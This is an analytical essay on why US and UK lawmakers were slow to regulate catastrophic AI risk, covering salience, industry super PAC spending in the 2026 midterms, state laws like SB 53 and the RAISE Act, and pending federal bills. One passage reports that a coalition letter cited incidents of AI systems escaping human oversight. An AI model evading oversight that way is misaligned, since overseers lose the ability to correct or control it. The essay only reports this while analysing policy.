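California and New York both passed laws on catastrophic AI risk in 2025, when hardly any Americans named AI among the country's main problems. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed one by early December 2026. Low salience therefore doesn't prevent all such laws, but it could still be preventing some.

Low salience holds back a particular bill, as campaigners claim, only if enough legislators already accept the policy and are holding back because they don't expect it to win them votes. Suppose 45 US senators support a bill to test AI systems, and another 20 would support it if enough voters cared. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so this one fails today but would pass if AI became a priority for voters. If only 10 more senators would support it, the same rise in salience would bring support to 55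 and the bill would still fail.

The rival explanations lead to different predictions about when governments will act.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low priority | Legislators act first on the AI issues that most voters care about | Laws pass on subjects that few voters rank highly |
| Industry opposition | Companies defeat or weaken bills they dislike, and candidates who favour regulation lose | Companies lose open fights |
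| Competition | Governments accept cheap rules but refuse to slow their own companies | A leading country slows down alone |
| Uninformed policymakers | Officials act once somebody explains the danger | Officials hear the case, agree and do little more |
| No agreed policy | Supporters of regulation back many different bills, and none gets a majority | Supporters unite behind one bill and it still stalls |
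| Many chances to block a law | Presidents and one-party state governments act sooner than Congress | A government that could easily pass a law does not |

An American bill usually has to get through a committee, win time on the House floor, pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. If a bill has a 70% chance at each of these five stages, its overall chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Removing one stage would raise that only to 24%. But public pressure could help at every stage, and if it raised each chance to 85%, the bill would have a 44% chance of becoming law. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how salience could matter a great deal even when the immediate cause of a bill's failure is a committee chair or a shortage of Republican votes.

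### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Budget bills of this type need only a simple majority in the Senate, so opponents couldn't rely on the 60-vote rule to stop the moratorium.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to delete the whole plan. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to delete his own plan once it was going to lose.

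Several large technology companies wanted the moratorium, and few voters were thinking about AI, so the vote counts against any simple rule that industry wins when salience is low. But the vote isn't good evidence that senators were worried about catastrophe, because many opponents were defending states' right to make their own laws, or defending existing protections for children and musicians.

That autumn, Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December. President Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order was much weaker than the measure Congress had refused to pass.

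By July 2026, supporters of a single national standard were offering safety rules in exchange for it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that varied by developer size. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its five original cosponsors included a Democrat, Lori Trahan.

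Meanwhile, some states had passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar requirements.

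The industry had more success in weakening state laws than in preventing them. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that many AI companies and investors opposed. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harms. In New York, Hochul insisted on changes that cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this, since few voters would notice the size of a fine.

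Both states had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers, so supporters of the bills didn't need Republican votes, which they would need in Congress. The state laws are good evidence that modest rules can pass at low salience, but only where few opponents can block them.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg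 Brockman.

Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The AI industry was paying for both sides of the argument, so "industry opposition" is a less precise explanation than it sounds.

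Leading the Future began 2026 with plans to spend $125 million and backed three winners in the first Republican primaries, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Axios considered all three almost certain to reach Congress, but Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina lost in November. By April, the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). AI and cryptocurrency groups had by then lost often in the Illinois primaries, according to Fortune (2026).

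The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all groups that favoured AI safety at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote.

Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had therefore helped defeat one supporter of regulation and elect another, while Public First had spent about twice as much but its preferred candidate lost. The primary can't show how many voters would choose a candidate for supporting AI regulation, because the two leading candidates both supported it.

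Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. In Calvin's view, the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made Bores better known, but so did his own side's much larger spending.

After that primary, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Industry observers thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have preferred likely winners because backing them buys goodwill cheaply and improves a group's record. For example, White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate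 was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

AI groups did spend money in some contested races. The table shows the results of several, taken from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| November race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future groups, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
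| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which favours stronger rules, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First network, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First network, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
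| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

The Republican lost every one of these races except Nebraska's, whichever side of the AI debate had backed or opposed them. Democrats won control of Congress that day, so the results show more about the parties' popularity than about AI policy. They are still evidence that AI money can't reliably decide elections. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

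Industry money could still affect legislators it never targets. If a senator drops a clause from a bill because she fears an advertising campaign, that won't appear in any count of election wins and losses. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence comes from this fear, which their losses should reduce. Losses have also hurt AI companies' reputation for winning elections, though they could rebuild it in 2028 with a larger budget.

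When AI seemed to move voters, the issue was usually data centres. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats, although those who advertised on the subject tended to do worse than those who didn't. None of these results shows that voters chose between candidates based on the candidates' positions on losing control of AI.

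### What changed in Washington in the autumn of 2026

In spring 2026, congressional offices expected AI to matter little to voters. Only 6% of the senior staff in the Punchbowl News survey put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans). More chose energy (14% overall and 19% of Republicans), and some of them may have been thinking of how data centres affect electricity bills.

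This survey supports one part of the low-salience explanation, since a politician who doesn't expect AI to win votes has less reason to spend time on it. But it doesn't show that staff would have recommended different policies if they had expected voters to care. It also came before the summer's incidents and the main election campaign.

On 16 September, a group of organisations sent a joint letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They cited a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped human oversight, and several accounts from whistleblowers. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They asked Congress to have the government set binding safety standards, to make independent evaluations compulsory, and to leave states free to pass stronger laws.

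Company leaders also called for a slowdown that month. In early October, OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. David Robinson, a member of its safety team, resigned and criticised the company's culture in an essay. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how Democrats published one proposal after another during these weeks. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted government and independent experts to oversee advanced models constantly. Others proposed making companies liable for harm, or creating public jobs for people who lost work to AI. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence.

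Over the same period, Gallup's technology category stayed at 1%. Politicians had started to act before AI became one of the country's main concerns.

Members of Congress may still have been responding to voters. AI had risen much faster in polls that let people choose several issues, and the midterm campaign gave politicians a reason to notice the anger about data centres. As Arnold argued, legislators also try to anticipate what a rival might use against them at the next election. So the autumn shows that members of Congress can write serious bills without mass salience, but not that they ignored public opinion. The incidents, the companies' warnings and the election all came within a few months, so their effects are very hard to separate.

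The White House moved further than Congress. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force then gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also say the administration already has, in effect, a system for approving such models before release. This is surprising because the president had argued that technology companies should regulate themselves.

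It also supports the view that Congress is slow because so many people can block a bill. The president faced the same companies, the same rivalry with China and the same public as Congress, but he didn't need the votes of 60 senators. The disadvantage is that he or a later president can abandon the policy just as easily.

Congress passed very little. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. One measure would have required developers of advanced AI to publish safety information, report incidents and accept outside audits. However, on 16 September the House had passed a bill about the effect of data centres on energy costs. It would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need.

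This contrast is some of the best evidence for the low-salience explanation. Both subjects involved the same industry and the same House leaders, and the House voted on the one that more voters cared about. But the energy bill was also much easier to pass, because it only required regulators to consider a standard, and technology companies had already pledged at the White House to pay for their electricity. Since the bill had both high salience and little opposition, this case doesn't show which mattered more.

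### Why the new bills have not advanced

By 4 December there were three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what companies would have to do before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval. A draft SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not satisfy the main demand in the September letter.

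The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what AI risk campaigns want. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would be enough to ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then companies might have several more generations of models.

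The history of the FRONTIER Act shows why supporters of AI regulation haven't been able to combine their votes. Obernolte's version offered national safety rules but limited what states could do, and many Democrats refused to consider it for that reason. Trahan's new version is easier for Democrats to support because it leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte, the earlier version's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined it. Adam Thierer, a critic of Cantwell's approach, said there would be no national deal unless she accepted limits on state laws.

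Higher salience would make both parties more eager to pass legislation, but it wouldn't settle this dispute. Voters who want AI companies to meet safety standards may have no view on whether the federal government or California should write them. Politicians could respond to public pressure by compromising, or by blaming the other party for the delay.

None of the three proposals had become law by that date. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, so they can schedule hearings and votes. They will still need Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three.

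Lack of information no longer seems to be holding back the leading sponsors, since their bills directly address dangers that politicians until recently mentioned only vaguely. It may still explain why many others are silent. By the spring of 2026, ControlAI had briefed only 18 members of Congress, and more than 90 congressional offices, according to Miotti and colleagues. But congressional leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a vote, and some of them were well aware of the issue. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue.

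### Britain: many supporters and no bill

In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants. The Labour Party won a large majority in 2024 after promising binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it had passed no such law by December 2026. This is strong evidence that the American system's many opportunities to block a bill are not the only cause of inaction.

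ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts and about three staff working on it. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sit in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sit in the devolved legislatures. Among the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it, about half went on to sign.

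That success rate supports ControlAI's view that many politicians have never heard the argument. It probably overstates how persuasive the briefings would be to other politicians, because those who agree to a meeting are likely to be more interested than those who ignore the invitation. The statement is also fairly easy to sign. It mentions the risk of extinction and the danger of superintelligence, but it asks the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation, not to introduce a ban.

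The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest in recent British political history. Its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. Their conclusion also depends on counting supporters in the Lords and the devolved legislatures. ControlAI won over about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly three a month, while the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 in about a year, or roughly seven a month. ControlAI's rate is still impressive for such a small team with a much less familiar cause.

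Supporters have done much less beyond signing. Miotti and colleagues count 21 public declarations in Britain that followed a briefing and mentioned extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. The House of Lords has also held two debates. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. This suggests that a briefing can change a politician's position in one meeting, but that changing what she works on takes much longer.

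Messages from constituents have so far contributed little. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which, according to the evaluation, produced 5 to 10 of the signatures. Meetings were far more productive. But messages may work better when a campaign is large enough to look like a movement. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in support of a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months later, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The main parties were also competing to look green at the time, so the messages were not the only cause.

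AI companies have much better access than campaigners do to the ministers who would have to introduce a bill. According to the evaluation, ministers had 530 meetings about AI with industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The technology department had nearly nine meetings with industry groups for every one with anyone else. As lgonza points out, ControlAI was mainly trying to meet backbenchers and peers, so the comparison is unequal. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies they want to invest in Britain. Still, the department hears from the industry about five times a week, so it will understand the industry's objections better than anyone else's.

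In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. He can't have made that choice out of ignorance of the risk, because he was warning about loss of control himself. Putting international principles first makes some sense for a country that is home to few of the leading companies, but less for testing and incident reports, which Britain could require of any company that wants to sell there.

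### Which obstacle matters for which goal

The explanations perform very differently depending on what a campaign is trying to achieve.

| Obstacle | Blocking a bad law | Passing modest rules | Agreeing an international pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low priority | Did not prevent success in 2025 | A serious obstacle in Congress, but not in California or New York | A serious obstacle, though removing it would not be enough |
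| Industry opposition | Failed to save the moratorium | Weakened state laws more than it stopped them | Probably much stronger than against modest rules |
| Competition | Did not save the moratorium | A minor obstacle | The main obstacle |
| Uninformed policymakers | Hardly mattered | A shrinking obstacle in Washington and London | Still important in countries that have barely discussed it |
| No agreed policy | Not an obstacle, since opponents could unite without one | Probably the most immediate obstacle in Congress | A major obstacle |
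| Many chances to block a law | Usually helps opponents | Major in Congress, minor in Britain | Major, since a US treaty needs two thirds of the Senate |

Campaigners can block a bad law even if AI isn't a national priority, but they need legislators to fear that voting for it could embarrass them, and they need allies who dislike it for their own reasons. The governors and attorneys general who fought the moratorium had far more influence than a similar number of ordinary voters.

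Passing modest rules through Congress is harder. If one voter in twenty chose candidates by their AI policy, House leaders would have more trouble leaving safety bills off the schedule, and more Republicans might follow Maloy. The two parties would still have to decide whether federal rules replace state ones. Low salience could well be what holds back a bill that negotiators from both parties have already agreed on, but no such bill existed in December 2026.

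The low-salience explanation fits Britain better. The government has the votes to pass a law, has promised one and accepts that the danger is real, but it lacks a strong reason to put the bill ahead of others and disappoint companies it wants to attract. Enough concerned voters in marginal seats could provide that reason, although ministers might still prefer to wait for other countries to act.

An international pause depends on several governments, and voters in one country can't remove the governments of the others. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem in any global safety strategy. If a third of Americans named AI as their country's main problem, the president would have a reason to open negotiations, but he would still need something to offer China and a way to verify its compliance. Strong public demand might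 make an American promise more believable, because a president who broke it would lose support at home. It might also push him to insist on tough-sounding terms that China would refuse. A treaty would also need the votes of 67 senators, seven more than the 60 that sponsors of ordinary safety bills are still trying to find.
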